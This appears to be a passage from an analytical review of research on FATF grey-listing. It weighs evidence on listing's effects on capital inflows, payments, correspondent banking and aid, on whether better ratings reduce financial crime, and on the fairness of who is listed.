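Capital inflows fall about twice as much after grey-listing in emerging and developing economies as in advanced ones. The advanced group contains few listings, and its estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero effect. The drop at the listing date differs by a similar ratio, at 1.6 percent in emerging and developing economies and 0.9 percent in advanced ones.

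The differences by openness are smaller, at about half a percentage point, but as expected, the effect is larger in more open economies. A country that trades a lot and lets foreign capital in and out freely depends more on foreign banks and investors, so it has more to lose when they become cautious. Grey-listing therefore puts less pressure on governments that have kept their economies closed.

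They did not split the countries by the size of their financial markets, so these results can't show whether small markets suffer most.

### Whether the listing causes the fall

The FATF lists countries because of problems that may also put off investors. Both studies control for each country's usual level of inflows, so long-standing bad governance does not distort the estimates, but a decline shortly before listing does.

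The IMF paper is especially vulnerable to this problem. Kida and Paetzold used the value of each domestic control from four quarters earlier, so that a fall in inflows could not change the controls. This was sensible, but it means their controls miss any trouble that began in the year before the listing. For example, the FATF listed Greece in February 2010, just as a debt crisis was driving away buyers of its bonds. Some of their estimates include Greece, but they use controls from early 2009.

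The FATF made 23 listings in February 2010 alone, including Greece's, so conditions in 2009 and 2010 have a large influence on the results. Controls for global economic conditions help, but they may not capture a shock that hit financially weak countries harder than strong ones.

Anticipation can bias the estimates in the opposite direction. A poor evaluation becomes public long before a listing, and investors who read it can leave early. Inflows are then already low at the listing, so the drop measured at that date understates the full effect. When Lagarda and Verastegui used the date of the first public announcement instead of the formal listing, the fall in capital inflows grew from 1.4 to 1.6 percent and the fall in bank inflows from 1.3 to 1.6 percent. Starting the count three quarters early, as in the IMF paper, captures investors who leave ahead of time but also more unrelated trouble,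 and researchers with quarterly data can't avoid both problems.

The IMF data also contain few listings, with listing observations making up only about 0.7 percent of the total. The data cover 81 countries over 72 quarters, which gives at most 5,832 observations, so at most about 41 are listing observations.

Kida and Paetzold tried to compensate by raising the share of listing quarters to about 2 percent. They deleted ordinary quarters at random, generated artificial listing quarters that resembled the real ones, and also tried both methods together. The estimated fall stayed between 6.3 and 7.5 percent, so the imbalance alone does not produce the result. But the artificial quarters add no new evidence. If a few of the real listings coincided with a crisis, the artificial ones repeat that crisis. Leaving out one listed country at a time would have been a better test, but Kida and Paetzold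 do not report doing this.

Even when a listing does cause capital flows to fall, it is hard to judge whether the fall is good or bad, because none of these data separate criminal money from lawful money. A country that loses only the proceeds of drug trafficking has gained from its listing. Lagarda and Verastegui argue that the falls are large enough to suggest that listing also harms some lawful trade and investment. This is very likely, because banks and investors are reacting to the country involved and usually have no evidence against a particular payment.

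### Why the two estimates differ

Neither a difference in units nor the mix of countries explains the gap between the two estimates. Both papers measured flows as a share of quarterly GDP, and Lagarda and Verastegui found a fall of only 2.5 percent when they looked at emerging and developing economies alone.

Comparing the annual figure of 0.6 percent of GDP with 7.6 percent can make the gap look much bigger than it is. The 0.6 percent figure spreads the 2.6 percent fall over all the years in the sample, including those when a country was not on the list. If a country's inflows stayed 2.6 percent of GDP lower for a whole year, the loss would be 2.6 percent of annual GDP. In the $100 billion economy, that is $2.6 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

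The choice of quarters explains part of the real difference. When Kida and Paetzold counted only the listing quarter and its two neighbours, they estimated a fall of 4.8 percent, with an interval from 1.5 to 8.1. The newer study's lasso and random-forest estimates for capital inflows, 2.6 and 2.3 percent, lie inside that interval, and its 1.4 percent jump at the listing date falls just outside it. The two studies clearly disagree only over the wider windows, which are the most likely to include unrelated trouble.

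Lagarda and Verastegui also controlled more tightly for world events by using a separate average for each quarter. Kida and Paetzold used one for each year and relied on their global variables to account for the rest. If money left emerging economies in general during a quarter when many countries were listed, the quarterly averages should remove more of that outflow from the estimated effect of listing.

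The smaller figures may be too small because of how the later quarters of a listing were treated. Countries often stay on the list for two or three years, but both studies counted only the quarters close to the announcement as listed. Kida and Paetzold dropped the next four quarters from the comparison. Lagarda and Verastegui seem to have kept them as normal quarters, although the country was usually still on the list. If inflows were still low then, their baseline was too low and they underestimated the drop.

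The two studies have closer estimates of net flows (inflows minus outflows). In the simple comparison from the IMF data, inflows fell by a little over 6 percent of GDP in the listing quarter and outflows fell by about 3 percent, a net loss of roughly 3 percent. Lagarda and Verastegui found that inflows fell by 1.4 percent and outflows rose by 1.2 percent at the listing date, a net loss of 2.7 percent. The studies differ on whether residents send more or less money abroad, but a central bank trying to protect its reserves would face a similar shortfall either way.

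A reasonable guess is that grey-listing reduces an emerging economy's inflows alone by 1 to 3 percent of quarterly GDP. Kida and Paetzold estimate 7.6 percent, but they note that only a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a bigger quarterly decline during the global financial crisis. A fall of that size lasting seven quarters would be a national emergency in many countries, and most listings have not led to one. But even a fall of 1 to 3 percent is evidence against the strongest version of Case-Ruchala and Nance's argument, in which governments fear a punishment that on average hardly exists.

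## Evidence from payment records, bank links and aid

Balance-of-payments statistics show how much money entered a country in a quarter, but not how many payments were involved, which countries sent them, or whether banks turned any away. Researchers have looked for these details in payment messages, aid records and links between banks. The payment messages are the most informative, and they suggest that payments to listed countries fall modestly and that the fall takes months to appear.

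### Counting payment messages

*The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) uses records from SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. The records show how many payments banks sent for customers between each pair of countries every month from January 2004 to August 2014. By the end of that period, banks were sending about 40 million a month.

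They estimated the effect of a listing with a Poisson regression, a method designed for counts. In simplified form it is

log E(Mᵢₜ) = θTᵢₜ + Xᵢₜ′δ + μᵢ + γₜ + τᵢt

M is the number of messages that country i received in month t, and T is 1 while the country is on the list. X contains controls such as armed conflict and the exchange rate. The other terms account for the country's usual level of payments (μ), events that affected every country that month (γ) and the country's own trend (τ). With all these terms included, the estimate of θ was −0.0855, which converts to a fall of 8.2 percent. The 95 percent interval runs from almost no change to a fall of about 15 percent.

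Collin and colleagues report a fall of 7 to 10 percent in their introduction and 8 to 11 percent in their results. Their four main coefficients convert to falls of 8 to 10 percent.

Payments *from* listed countries did not fall, and in some versions of the analysis they rose slightly. If listing worked by leading foreign banks to close the accounts of banks in listed countries, it should disrupt payments in both directions. The one-sided fall fits better with foreign banks refusing or discouraging particular payments to listed countries.

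The timing also fits poorly with the usual explanation. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the sudden drop in inflows to compliance software that banks update when the FATF publishes its list. Monthly data should be well suited to detecting this, yet payments received showed no clear change in the month of the listing or the next four, and fell only after that. Banks may need several months to review their customers and close accounts, but that would be a slower, more deliberate process than a software update.

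The wording of the listing made little difference to payments. Before 2016 the FATF had a milder category, for which it asked other countries to consider its information, and a harsher one, for which it asked them to consider the risks. Payments received fell by about 8 percent for countries in the milder category and 10 percent for those in the harsher one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Payments to Iran and North Korea, the two countries subject to countermeasures, fell by a third or more, but both were also under international sanctions.

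### Who stops paying

Collin and colleagues registered their hypotheses before publishing the results, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction. They had not yet carried out everything they had planned. They expected the largest cuts to come from the United States, other FATF members and countries with strong anti-money-laundering systems, where banks have most to fear from regulators.

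They found almost the reverse. In their preferred estimates, payments to listed countries from FATF members did not fall, while payments from non-members fell by about a quarter. Payments from the United States did not fall either. But payments from countries whose own banks had branches in the United States fell by about 13 percent, and many of those countries are FATF members. These results are hard to reconcile, and I would not rely heavily on any one of them.

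One possible explanation is that banks in poorer countries give up the business because they can't check customers cheaply, while banks in stricter countries may keep sending the money but charge more. *Clean Money, High Costs?* (Stebunovs, 2025) found that money-laundering risk raises the cost of cross-border payments more in advanced economies with strong enforcement than in developing countries with weak enforcement. A count of payment messages would not show that increase.

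Rerouting could also produce this pattern, because SWIFT records usually show each leg of a payment separately. If a bank in Ghana stops paying a listed country directly and sends the money through London instead, the records show fewer payments from Ghana and more from Britain, although the same money arrives. The researchers found signs of such rerouting, but these disappeared when they allowed for each country's trend.

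### Links between banks

There is little direct evidence on whether grey-listing causes banks to lose their last dollar correspondent account, which is a much bigger problem for a bank than slow payments.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* cites a 2023 U4 review by Caitlin Maslen, *The impact of grey listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF)*, as documenting fewer correspondent banking links after listing. Maslen collected no original data on these links, but the review reports that checks on Mauritius delayed payments and that South Africa's central bank feared losing correspondents. The rating agency S&P expected South African banks to keep theirs.

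The cost of checks gives banks a plausible reason to leave a market. Collin and colleagues report that one UK bank told researchers enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000 to the cost of a correspondent account, which normally took no more than £2,400 to maintain. That would make the account roughly four to nine times as expensive, which would be hard to justify in most small markets.

However, correspondent banks have also withdrawn from countries for reasons unrelated to the grey list. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023) reports that correspondent banking declined more than average in the region, especially for small local banks and the major currencies. The region includes Fiji, Samoa, Solomon Islands and Tonga, none of which the FATF listed between 2004 and mid-2014. A study that only counted links before and after a listing would therefore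 attribute part of a wider decline to the FATF.

Losing correspondent banks does not necessarily reduce a country's payments in the same proportion. Between 2012 and 2015, a country with 1 percent fewer correspondents typically had 0.82 percent fewer payments, and their total value was 1.3 percent lower. But banks also close accounts because business has fallen, so these figures do not show whether the loss of correspondents or the drop in payments came first.

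### Aid and official lending

Aid is a useful comparison because governments and development banks decide where it goes. A fall in aid after a listing would reflect officials' decisions, whether or not private banks responded to the list.

De Koker and colleagues (2023) studied 177 countries from 2000 to 2020, using annual data and controlling for fixed differences between countries. They found that listing was associated with less development aid and World Bank lending, as Maslen reports, and that the reduction continued after countries left the list. They attribute this to officials hesitating to commit money while a country's status is uncertain, but do not claim to have proved that listing was the cause.

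Other studies make that explanation doubtful. Collin and colleagues found that aid payments, if anything, rose in listed countries after 2008. In the 2024 version of their study, Case-Ruchala and Nance found a fall in World Bank aid with one method, but not with the newer method they also used for bank lending. A fall in aid that outlasts the listing could reflect lasting stigma, but it could also mean that the countries were getting richer and qualified for less aid, or that a conflict had driven donors away.

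Official pressure is clear in at least one case. The IMF made removal from the grey list a condition of its $6 billion programme for Pakistan, which the FATF had listed in 2018. Such a condition gives a government good reason to complete its action plan whatever foreign banks do, and it means a listing can have financial consequences without any private market reaction.

### Costs that come from the reforms

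Grey-listing can also reduce payments because a listed country has to tighten its rules. In *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, RUSI, a British security think tank, draws mainly on Nigeria to argue that the main effects on people's access to banking are indirect. Under pressure to complete an action plan, a government demands more checks, banks face higher costs, and some customers lose access to accounts. Cross-border payment records do not show whether people can still open accounts at home.

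Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that the stronger policies that follow FATF evaluations reduced trade between pairs of countries by 4 percent on average, but raised foreign direct investment by 8 percent. Trade fell by much less where a country's rules became more like its partner's. They studied evaluations rather than listings, so their results do not contradict the falls in investment reported in the IMF paper. The results suggest that some of the lost trade blamed on a listing may come from the new checks, and that a country could gain investors once the reforms are done.

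### The studies that found little or nothing

Kudrle (2009) studied 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 and found little systematic effect of listing on their share of offshore banking. Collin and colleagues discount this result because fines for failing to prevent money laundering were much smaller then. Their data give that argument only limited support, since the estimated fall in payments was about 7 percent after mid-2009 and 8 percent over the whole period. Tax havens may be unusual because some of their customers want secrecy, and a listing could even advertise it.

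Balakina and colleagues (2017) used annual data on 126 countries and found that listing had no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' total claims. They tried various regression models and considered whether transaction volume itself affects which countries are listed, according to the EU Tax Observatory. Annual data can still miss a fall that lasts only a few months.

Mariani and Nel (2022), whose work Maslen summarises, tried to predict how listing would affect South Africa. They found no fall in capital flows after Uganda, Ethiopia and Tunisia were listed, but with so few countries, only a large fall would have been detectable.

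Farias and Almeida (2014), in *Does Saying 'Yes' to Capital Inflows Necessarily Mean Good Business?*, studied 36 Latin American and Caribbean jurisdictions from 1960 to 2010 and found that poor anti-laundering ratings, blacklisting and corruption were associated with lower investment, foreign direct investment and credit. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* wrongly places their paper in this group, describing it as a study of stock markets and exchange rates that found almost no effect. Their findings are still weak evidence about the grey list, because the FATF published no list for the first 40 years of the study period and corruption alone can deter investors.

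Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) provide the most serious null result. When they added back countries with missing data, the fall of about 14 percent in bank lending that Morse found shrank to almost nothing. When they instead filled the gaps with estimated values, it became a rise of about 5 percent, also indistinguishable from zero. They then extended the data to 2000–2020 and used the newer method. The central estimate was a rise of about 14 percent with yearly data and a fall of 9 percent with quarterly data, and neither was statistically significant. They also found no significant effect on foreign direct investment or portfolio inflows.

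Their newer method still counts a country as listed after the FATF removes it. They tried to limit this problem by interpreting only the first four years after listing, but the typical stay on the list was 3.5 years, so some countries had left before that period ended.

| Study | Data | Result | What the data miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collin and colleagues | Monthly payment counts, 2004–2014 | 8–10% fewer received; no consistent change in payments sent | Value, price, final destination |
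| De Koker and colleagues | Annual aid and lending, 177 countries | Lower | Why donors cut |
| Farias and Almeida | Investment and credit, 36 jurisdictions | Lower | Separate effect of listing |
| Kudrle | Offshore banking, 38 havens | Little effect | Ordinary economies |
| Balakina and colleagues | Annual bank claims, 126 countries | No consistent effect | Short-lived falls |
| Mariani and Nel | Capital flows after listings, 2010–2022 | Little effect | Small changes |
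| Case-Ruchala and Nance | Bank liabilities, investment and aid, 2000–2020 | No significant effect | Small changes |

### Weak data or a weak effect?

Both are probably true. The ranges in Case-Ruchala and Nance's study are so wide that even their yearly estimate is consistent with a 20 percent fall in bank liabilities. Such a test cannot rule out a fall of 5 or 10 percent, and most of the older studies were no better able to detect one.

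But the use of annual data can't be the whole explanation. Collin and colleagues ran the same regression on monthly and annual data. For the whole period, the fall was about 8 percent in both. For the later years, it was about 7 percent in the monthly data and just under 4 percent in the annual data. Annual data can therefore hide nearly half the effect, but the effect did not disappear.

The evidence is more consistent with an average loss of less than a third of a country's foreign finance, with large losses in some countries and little effect in many. If listing regularly cut foreign finance by a third, several of these studies should have found it. The payment result supports the capital-flow studies only on the direction of the effect, not on its suggested size of 1 to 3 percent of quarterly GDP, because many customer payments are for exports, which are not capital inflows, and a count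 of messages has no fixed value in dollars.

### Money that moves outside the banks

All these studies miss transfers made outside banks. A worker in Dubai who finds that a bank transfer home has become slow or expensive can give cash to an informal dealer instead. The dealer phones a partner in the worker's home country, who pays the family from cash already there. The two dealers settle their debt later, perhaps by shipping goods at a false price. No bank sends a payment message for the money the family receives.

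*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* acknowledges that its foreign-exchange data also miss money-transfer businesses and stablecoins, crypto-assets designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. Lagarda and Verastegui raise the possibility of diversion but do not measure it. The small rise in untraced money in the IMF data does not show whether payments were diverted, because national statisticians may miss both a payment and the goods used to settle it.

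Diversion would make the economic harm smaller than it appears in the bank data, since some of the missing payments would still arrive. It would also defeat part of the purpose of the listing by moving money from banks that keep records to dealers who may not. Surveys of families who receive money from abroad, taken before and after a listing, could help measure how much money moves this way.

Criminals may not need to stop using banks. Collin and colleagues point out that payments out of listed countries did not fall, so the extra scrutiny may do little to keep illicit money out of the wider financial system.

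## Whether better ratings mean less financial crime

The FATF has done a great deal to change countries' laws and has made some progress in getting their institutions to work. Nobody has convincingly shown that it has reduced financial crime, mainly because nobody can measure money laundering well enough to tell whether it has fallen.

*Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (Halliday, Levi and Reuter, 2014) explicitly distinguishes a fall in crime from a fall that the rules caused. Suppose a country passes a law creating a financial intelligence unit, and the police use the unit's reports to break up a drug network that would otherwise have survived. Trafficking falls by 10 percent, but partly because other gangs have found a better route through a neighbouring country. Only the part of the fall that comes from breaking up the network is a success for the rules.

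### How far results lag behind laws

In its review of the fourth round, FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of countries had satisfactorily implemented the Recommendations in law, up from 36 percent in 2012. This wording is misleading, because the chart's note suggests that 76 percent is the average share of a country's 40 legal ratings that are compliant or largely compliant. That is a much easier standard than satisfying all 40. On the same kind of average, only 21 percent of effectiveness ratings were high or substantial.

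The table compares these figures with counts from two later FATF rating tables, for the fourth round (FATF 2025) and the fifth (FATF 2026).

| Group | Legal ratings compliant or largely compliant | Effectiveness ratings high or substantial |
|---|---|---|
| 120 jurisdictions, fourth round | 76% | 21% |
| *of which* FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| *of which* members of regional bodies only | 73% | 14% |
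| First 30 jurisdictions alphabetically, when evaluated | 65% | 20% |
| The same 30 after follow-up | 78% | 20% (not rated again) |
| 7 countries in the fifth round, to May 2026 | 93% | 56% |
| *of which* 5 FATF members | 93% | 47% |

Part of the gap in the 2022 figures comes from comparing ratings of different ages. The FATF used the latest legal ratings, including upgrades during follow-up, but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. For the 30 jurisdictions from Albania to Cape Verde, the gap was 45 percentage points when the assessors reported and 58 points after follow-up. We can't tell from the additional 13 points whether the institutions were still performing as badly as before.

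The gap between a country's legal ratings and its outcome ratings can be wide even on the day of the evaluation. In 2024 the British Virgin Islands had satisfactory ratings on 36 of the 40 Recommendations but no outcome rated above moderate. Australia had only 24 satisfactory ratings in 2015 but achieved five of the 11 outcomes to at least a substantial extent. These are extreme cases. Across the 30 jurisdictions, the number of satisfactory legal ratings and the number of good outcomes had a correlation of about 0.5, so countries with better laws tend to get better outcome ratings. This may be because rich countries with capable civil services do well on both.

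The worst results are in areas that depend on private firms. In the 2022 review, 97 percent of countries were rated low or moderate for preventing laundering in the private sector, and only 10 percent had effective supervision. About half had adequate rules on beneficial ownership, but only 9 percent applied them with substantial success.

Terrorist financing shows the same pattern. Morse found that nearly all listed countries passed strong laws against it. Yet the FATF reported in 2025 that nearly 70 percent of jurisdictions have major or structural weaknesses in prosecuting it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fragmented rules worldwide heighten the stakes for financial compliance*.

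The FATF attributes this to governments often not having had time to put new policies into effect before the assessors arrive. If that were the main problem, effectiveness should improve considerably in the fifth round. The first seven countries did better than the fourth-round average, but much of the improvement came from Latvia and Serbia, which together got good ratings on 17 of 22 outcomes. The five FATF members got good ratings on 47 percent of outcomes, compared with 43 percent for members in the fourth round.

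Between its 2016 and 2026 evaluations, Austria's satisfactory legal ratings rose from 26 to 39. Three outcomes were rated substantial or high each time, though not the same three. The rating for information on beneficial owners rose from moderate to high, and those for the use of financial intelligence and the prosecution of laundering rose from low to moderate. The ratings for international cooperation and sanctions against weapons proliferators fell. Austria's outcomes improved more than Belgium's, but much less than the change in its laws would suggest.

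### What an effectiveness rating measures

Halliday and colleagues studied evaluations the IMF carried out before assessors began rating results in 2013. They conducted more than 65 interviews in the IMF's legal department, examined assessments of Armenia, Germany, Mauritius and the Netherlands, and visited the last three. Four countries cannot represent the whole system, but the researchers had unusually good access to the IMF and took no money from it.

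They found no serious research linking better compliance scores to less laundering, either over time or between countries. Some highly corrupt countries with huge flows of illicit money were rated about the same on core Recommendations as much cleaner countries. In Mauritius, the assessors marked supervision down in 2008 partly because the rules on money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses were not explicit enough. The method did not require them to find out whether much criminal money passed through those businesses.

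Halliday and colleagues welcomed the new effectiveness ratings as a significant advance, but warned that outcomes might be so hard to measure that assessors would count activity instead.

Halliday and colleagues classify most of FATF's 11 outcomes as carrying out the programme, and none requires evidence that crime has fallen. Latvia's high rating for confiscation in 2026 is good evidence that its authorities take money from criminals, but it does not show whether criminals there earn less than they used to.

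Counts of enforcement activity can rise while financial crime gets worse. Suppose a country has 10,000 money launderers and convicts 100 of them. A few years later it has 20,000 and convicts 200. Convictions have doubled, but a launderer's chance of being convicted is still 1 percent. Assessors look at more than totals, but they have no reliable count of launderers, so they can't calculate that chance.

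Levi, Reuter and Halliday returned to this question in *Can the AML/CTF systems be evaluated without better data?* (2018), after the new ratings had come into use. They found no credible estimates of the total amount laundered, nationally or globally, or of most of the serious harms the rules are meant to prevent. A country therefore cannot be rated on whether laundering has gone down. But they credited the system with harmonising laws and institutions, which makes it easier for police in different countries to work together.

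The FATF could reasonably argue that prosecutions and confiscations are the best evidence available, and that a country with neither is unlikely to be controlling money laundering. That justifies using them to find weak systems, but it is a much weaker reason to treat a better rating as proof of less crime.

### Superficial compliance in poor countries

Azinge-Egbiri and co-authors argued in 2025 that listing traps poor countries in superficial compliance. A poor country under threat of listing has few specialists and little time. It can draft a law with a handful of lawyers, perhaps with foreign help, but building a working fraud squad takes years of training and a budget that parliament may prefer to spend elsewhere. The government therefore passes laws and gets credit for them, but still has the same weak police force at the next evaluation.

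Botswana's record roughly fits this argument. In 2017 it had satisfactory ratings on only two Recommendations. By January 2023, after extensive legislation, it had them on 32. Bhutan went from 14 to 32 between 2016 and 2023. The FATF's table still shows low ratings on nine outcomes for each country, but these date from the original evaluations, so they cannot show whether the new laws work in practice. The next round of evaluations will be the first proper check.

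Some countries also appear to prepare specifically for the assessors. Nearly two-thirds of the 59 countries sampled in the 2022 review had completed their risk assessments in the year before the assessors' visit. A government that wanted the assessment for its own use would have no particular reason to finish it then. But a deadline can also prompt useful work, and more than half of the countries had never assessed these risks before.

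Anti-laundering policy can't remove some of the obstacles. Halliday and colleagues report that many IMF staff agree with academic specialists that a country is very unlikely to meet the FATF's objectives without basics such as the rule of law and low corruption. A prosecutor can't do much with an excellent laundering statute if the judge takes bribes. Pressure to fix the statute may then divert limited attention from the courts, which needed it more.

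However, countries can no longer escape scrutiny by passing laws alone. Grenada recently received upgrades on ten Recommendations and now has satisfactory ratings on 31 of 40, but its effectiveness ratings keep it in enhanced follow-up, according to AMLP Forum's *FATF reports that Grenada has lifted several technical compliance ratings*. Most grey-list action plans also require more than legislation.

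The trap is therefore a plausible account of what happens in some countries, but not an established general effect of listing. Establishing that would require showing that listed countries end up with weaker institutions, relative to their laws, than similar countries that were not listed. Members of the regional bodies are much less effective than FATF members, but this is not enough evidence, because most of them are poorer and their institutions were probably weaker to begin with.

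### Confiscations against criminal proceeds

Ronald Pol has made the harshest assessment of the whole system. In *Uncomfortable truths?* (2018), he called it almost completely ineffective in disrupting illicit finance and serious crime, but acknowledged that some of the data were poorly substantiated. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), he criticised the effectiveness ratings as simplistic measures that cannot assess outcomes, and tried to work out how much money the system takes from criminals.

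Criminals make roughly $3 trillion a year worldwide, and authorities confiscate roughly $3 billion of it, or about 0.1 percent. Pol puts the effect of anti-laundering policy slightly lower, since police would have recovered some of the money without it. He also estimates that firms spend over $300 billion a year on compliance, more than a hundred times what authorities recover.

The $3 trillion estimate is very uncertain. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminal proceeds were worth 3.6 percent of world output, with a range from 2.3 to 5.5 percent. It combined earlier studies, many of which rested on rough guesses. Researchers also disagree about which crimes to count, and whether they include tax evasion can alone change the total a great deal. In a world economy of $85 trillion, the UN range gives proceeds of about $2 trillion to $4.7 trillion, which puts the share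 confiscated between 0.06 and 0.15 percent.

Uncertainty about the size of criminal proceeds hardly affects the conclusion that authorities recover very little of them. Proceeds would have to be a tenth of Pol's figure for the recovered share to reach even 1 percent. The amount confiscated is also uncertain, because many countries publish poor records or none. Europol's estimate of the share confiscated in the European Union in 2010 to 2014 was about ten times Pol's, but still only 1.1 percent. In its 2022 review, the FATF also said that countries recover only "a tiny fraction" of criminal proceeds.

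Confiscation is only one way to make crime less profitable, so the small share confiscated doesn't show that the rules have almost no effect on crime. If a fraudster gives up because he cannot open a bank account, there are no proceeds to confiscate. The rules may also make laundering more expensive. If criminals launder half of the $3 trillion and the controls raise launderers' fees by one percentage point, criminals pay an extra $15 billion a year, five times what authorities confiscate. That would be only a partial success, because the money would go to the launderers. Nobody knows whether the rules have these effects, and Pol's ratio would not change much if they did.

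The FATF has responded by trying to increase recoveries. In 2022 its members committed to strengthening national rules on asset recovery and the regional networks investigators use to trace property abroad. In 2023 it toughened the Recommendations on confiscation, and assessors are applying the new standard in the fifth round. If this works, confiscations should rise over the next several years. They are one of the few results that governments could measure in money. A tenfold increase on Pol's figures would still recover only about 1 percent of criminal proceeds.

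### Studies that compare ratings with crime

Very few studies have tested whether better ratings or removal from the grey list are associated with less crime. The economist Joras Ferwerda found in 2009 that countries with stronger anti-laundering policies had lower crime rates, and that international cooperation seemed to matter most. This is some evidence in the FATF's favour, but well-governed countries tend to have both stricter policies and less crime, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policies from that of good governance by comparing countries. The study also predates the effectiveness ratings and the present grey list.

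The studies of terrorism discussed earlier have conflicting results, and none is good evidence of causation. There seems to be no cross-country study of whether confiscations or complex prosecutions stay higher after a country leaves the grey list, which is surprising given how many action plans require them.

A quick but imperfect test is whether reformed countries do better on an independent index of laundering risk. The best-known index, the Basel AML Index, scores countries from 0 to 10, with 10 the highest risk. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) reports that 70 percent of jurisdictions in sub-Saharan Africa improved that year and that six left the grey list. Mozambique, Burkina Faso and Nigeria, which all left in October 2025, were among the four biggest improvers in the world.

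The Basel AML Index is not independent evidence that better FATF ratings reduce financial crime, because those ratings make up 35 percent of the index. If a country's FATF component improves by two points and nothing else changes, its overall risk score falls by 0.7, which is a large change in an index whose world average moved only from 5.30 to 5.28 in a year. Boguslavska also says that the index covers vulnerability to financial crime and the capacity to counter it, not how much laundering takes place.

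Researchers testing the FATF's effect on crime should avoid any index that contains FATF ratings. Banks face the same problem when they use the Basel index to check the FATF's opinion of a country, because the index is partly based on those ratings.

### What a convincing test would need

The hardest part of testing whether better ratings mean less financial crime is finding a measure of laundering that does not depend on how hard the police look for it. One candidate is the fee launderers charge. If a launderer used to keep 5 percent of a drug dealer's money and now keeps 15 percent, laundering has become riskier or harder, and the dealer's income has dropped by about a tenth. Police learn these fees from informants, undercover work and seized messages. An agency that recorded them the same way every year would have a nearly direct measure of whether the controls hurt criminals.

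Researchers could also pose as customers and try to set up anonymous companies or open accounts with inadequate documents. This tests whether firms carry out their checks, but not what real criminals do. For fraud, surveys of victims are better than police records, because many victims never report the crime, and more may report it if the police become more efficient.

Much of the other data already exists in banks, intelligence units, police files and courts, but countries do not record it in comparable form. One country may count each defendant as a case while another counts each investigation. A useful dataset would track each suspicious-transaction report and record whether it led to an investigation, a conviction or recovered money. Assessors could then tell whether a rise in reports had improved enforcement or only added to analysts' workload.

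It is also hard to know what would have happened without an evaluation. Because the fifth round spreads evaluations over several years, researchers could compare countries that go early with similar countries that go late, starting before either group begins to prepare. The comparison would be much more reliable if the FATF drew lots to decide the order among countries of similar risk and size. This would add little work for the FATF, since all of them have to be evaluated eventually.

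A test of whether better ratings reduce financial crime would have to include neighbouring countries. If stricter checks in one country send its launderers across the border, crime falls in that country but not across the region. The test would also have to run for perhaps five to ten years, since complicated cases take that long to reach a final confiscation order.

Even a good test could easily miss a modest effect, because there are only about 200 jurisdictions and crime rates change for many reasons. Price data and victim surveys from 20 or 30 countries would still be a large improvement on the present evidence, and the FATF could ask for them without changing its Recommendations.

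## Who gets listed, and the complaint of unfairness

Nobody can say how much crime a grey listing prevents, so it matters who bears the cost. Nearly all listed countries are outside the FATF, and most are not rich. Many of their governments think the system is unfair, and they are partly right. But non-members also have much weaker ratings, and the FATF applies the same published tests to everyone. The tests themselves are easier to criticise, because they count a country's weaknesses regardless of how much damage each one does abroad. This helps a large financial centre with only one or two serious gaps, such as the United States.

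### The record

The FATF added 55 names to the grey list between January 2018 and October 2026. The table sorts them by the World Bank's income groups of July 2025, so a few countries appear in a different group from the one they were in when the FATF listed them. The table leaves out the first years of the present system, when the FATF divided countries into more categories.

| | January 2018 to October 2024 | November 2024 to October 2026 |
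|---|---|---|
| High income | 11 | 2 |
| Upper-middle income | 9 | 2 |
| Lower-middle income | 20 | 4 |
| Low income | 6 | 0 |
| Unclassified (Venezuela) | 1 | 0 |
| **All listings** | **47** | **8** |
| *of which* FATF members | 3 | 0 |
| *of which* least developed countries | 12 | 2 |

Listings before November 2024 fell most heavily on lower-middle-income countries such as Kenya, Pakistan and Vietnam, which as a group are about 23 percent of the world's economies but account for 43 percent of the listings. High-income economies are about 40 percent of the total but account for only 23 percent of the listings. The poorest countries were listed roughly in proportion to their number.

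Most of the rich places that have been listed are small. The 11 high-income places listed before November 2024 were the Bahamas, Barbados, Bulgaria, the Cayman Islands, Croatia, Gibraltar, Iceland, Malta, Monaco, Panama and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had by far the largest economy among them.

The difference by membership is larger. The FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* puts the whole network at 205 jurisdictions, 38 of which are member countries. If the FATF had listed members as often as everyone else, about ten of the 55 listings would have been of members, but only three were: Iceland, Turkey and South Africa. Going back to 2010 adds Greece, Argentina and an earlier listing of Turkey. No member has been on the list since South Africa left it. Kuwait comes closest, because it belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is a member.

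The two columns can't show whether the October 2024 criteria made listing fairer, because the FATF applies the criteria only from the new round of evaluations, and all eight later listings followed evaluations from the old round. None of the eight was a low-income country, but that is probably chance, since only one would be expected at the earlier rate.

### Rules that members make for everyone else

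Governments outside the FATF complain that a club of 38 countries writes rules for 167 other jurisdictions and then punishes them for breaking those rules. The members decide on the Recommendations, the evaluation method and the lists, and choose the officers. In June 2026 they welcomed Giles Thompson of the United Kingdom as the next president and approved Vivek Aggarwal of India as next vice president, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026).

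The FATF usually answers that every jurisdiction in the network has committed to the standards at the highest political level. This is true, but the commitment isn't entirely voluntary, because a country that joins neither the FATF nor a regional body comes under review for that reason alone.

A better answer is that non-members have worse ratings. In the fourth round, the average non-member had weak ratings on between nine and ten of the 11 outcomes, compared with about six for the average member. A country with nine weak ratings, at least two of them low, qualifies for referral, so the average non-member is at or close to the threshold and the average member is well short of it.

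Since 2018 the FATF has listed about 8 percent of its member countries and 31 percent of other jurisdictions. A modest difference in average ratings could explain most of this gap, because only the worst performers are listed. A proper test would compare how often members and non-members were listed among all countries that met a referral threshold. This would not be difficult, since the ratings are public.

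The complaint about who writes the rules would remain, though. Members designed the standard around the financial systems they already had, in which most people used banks and most companies were in a register. A country where people mainly use cash therefore starts further from meeting it.

### States with few officials

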